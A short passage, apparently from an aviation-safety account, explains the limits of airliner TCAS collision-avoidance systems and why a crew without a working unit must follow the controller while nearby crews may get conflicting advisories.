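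Some crews can't follow the rule. On the Tupolev, TCAS gave no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, and it couldn't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Each airliner carried only one TCAS and could legally fly for up to ten days with it out of order. A crew without TCAS has to follow the controller, while another crew nearby may receive an advisory that the controller doesn't know about. The working TCAS can track the other aircraft's climb or descent but can't predict the controller's next instruction.
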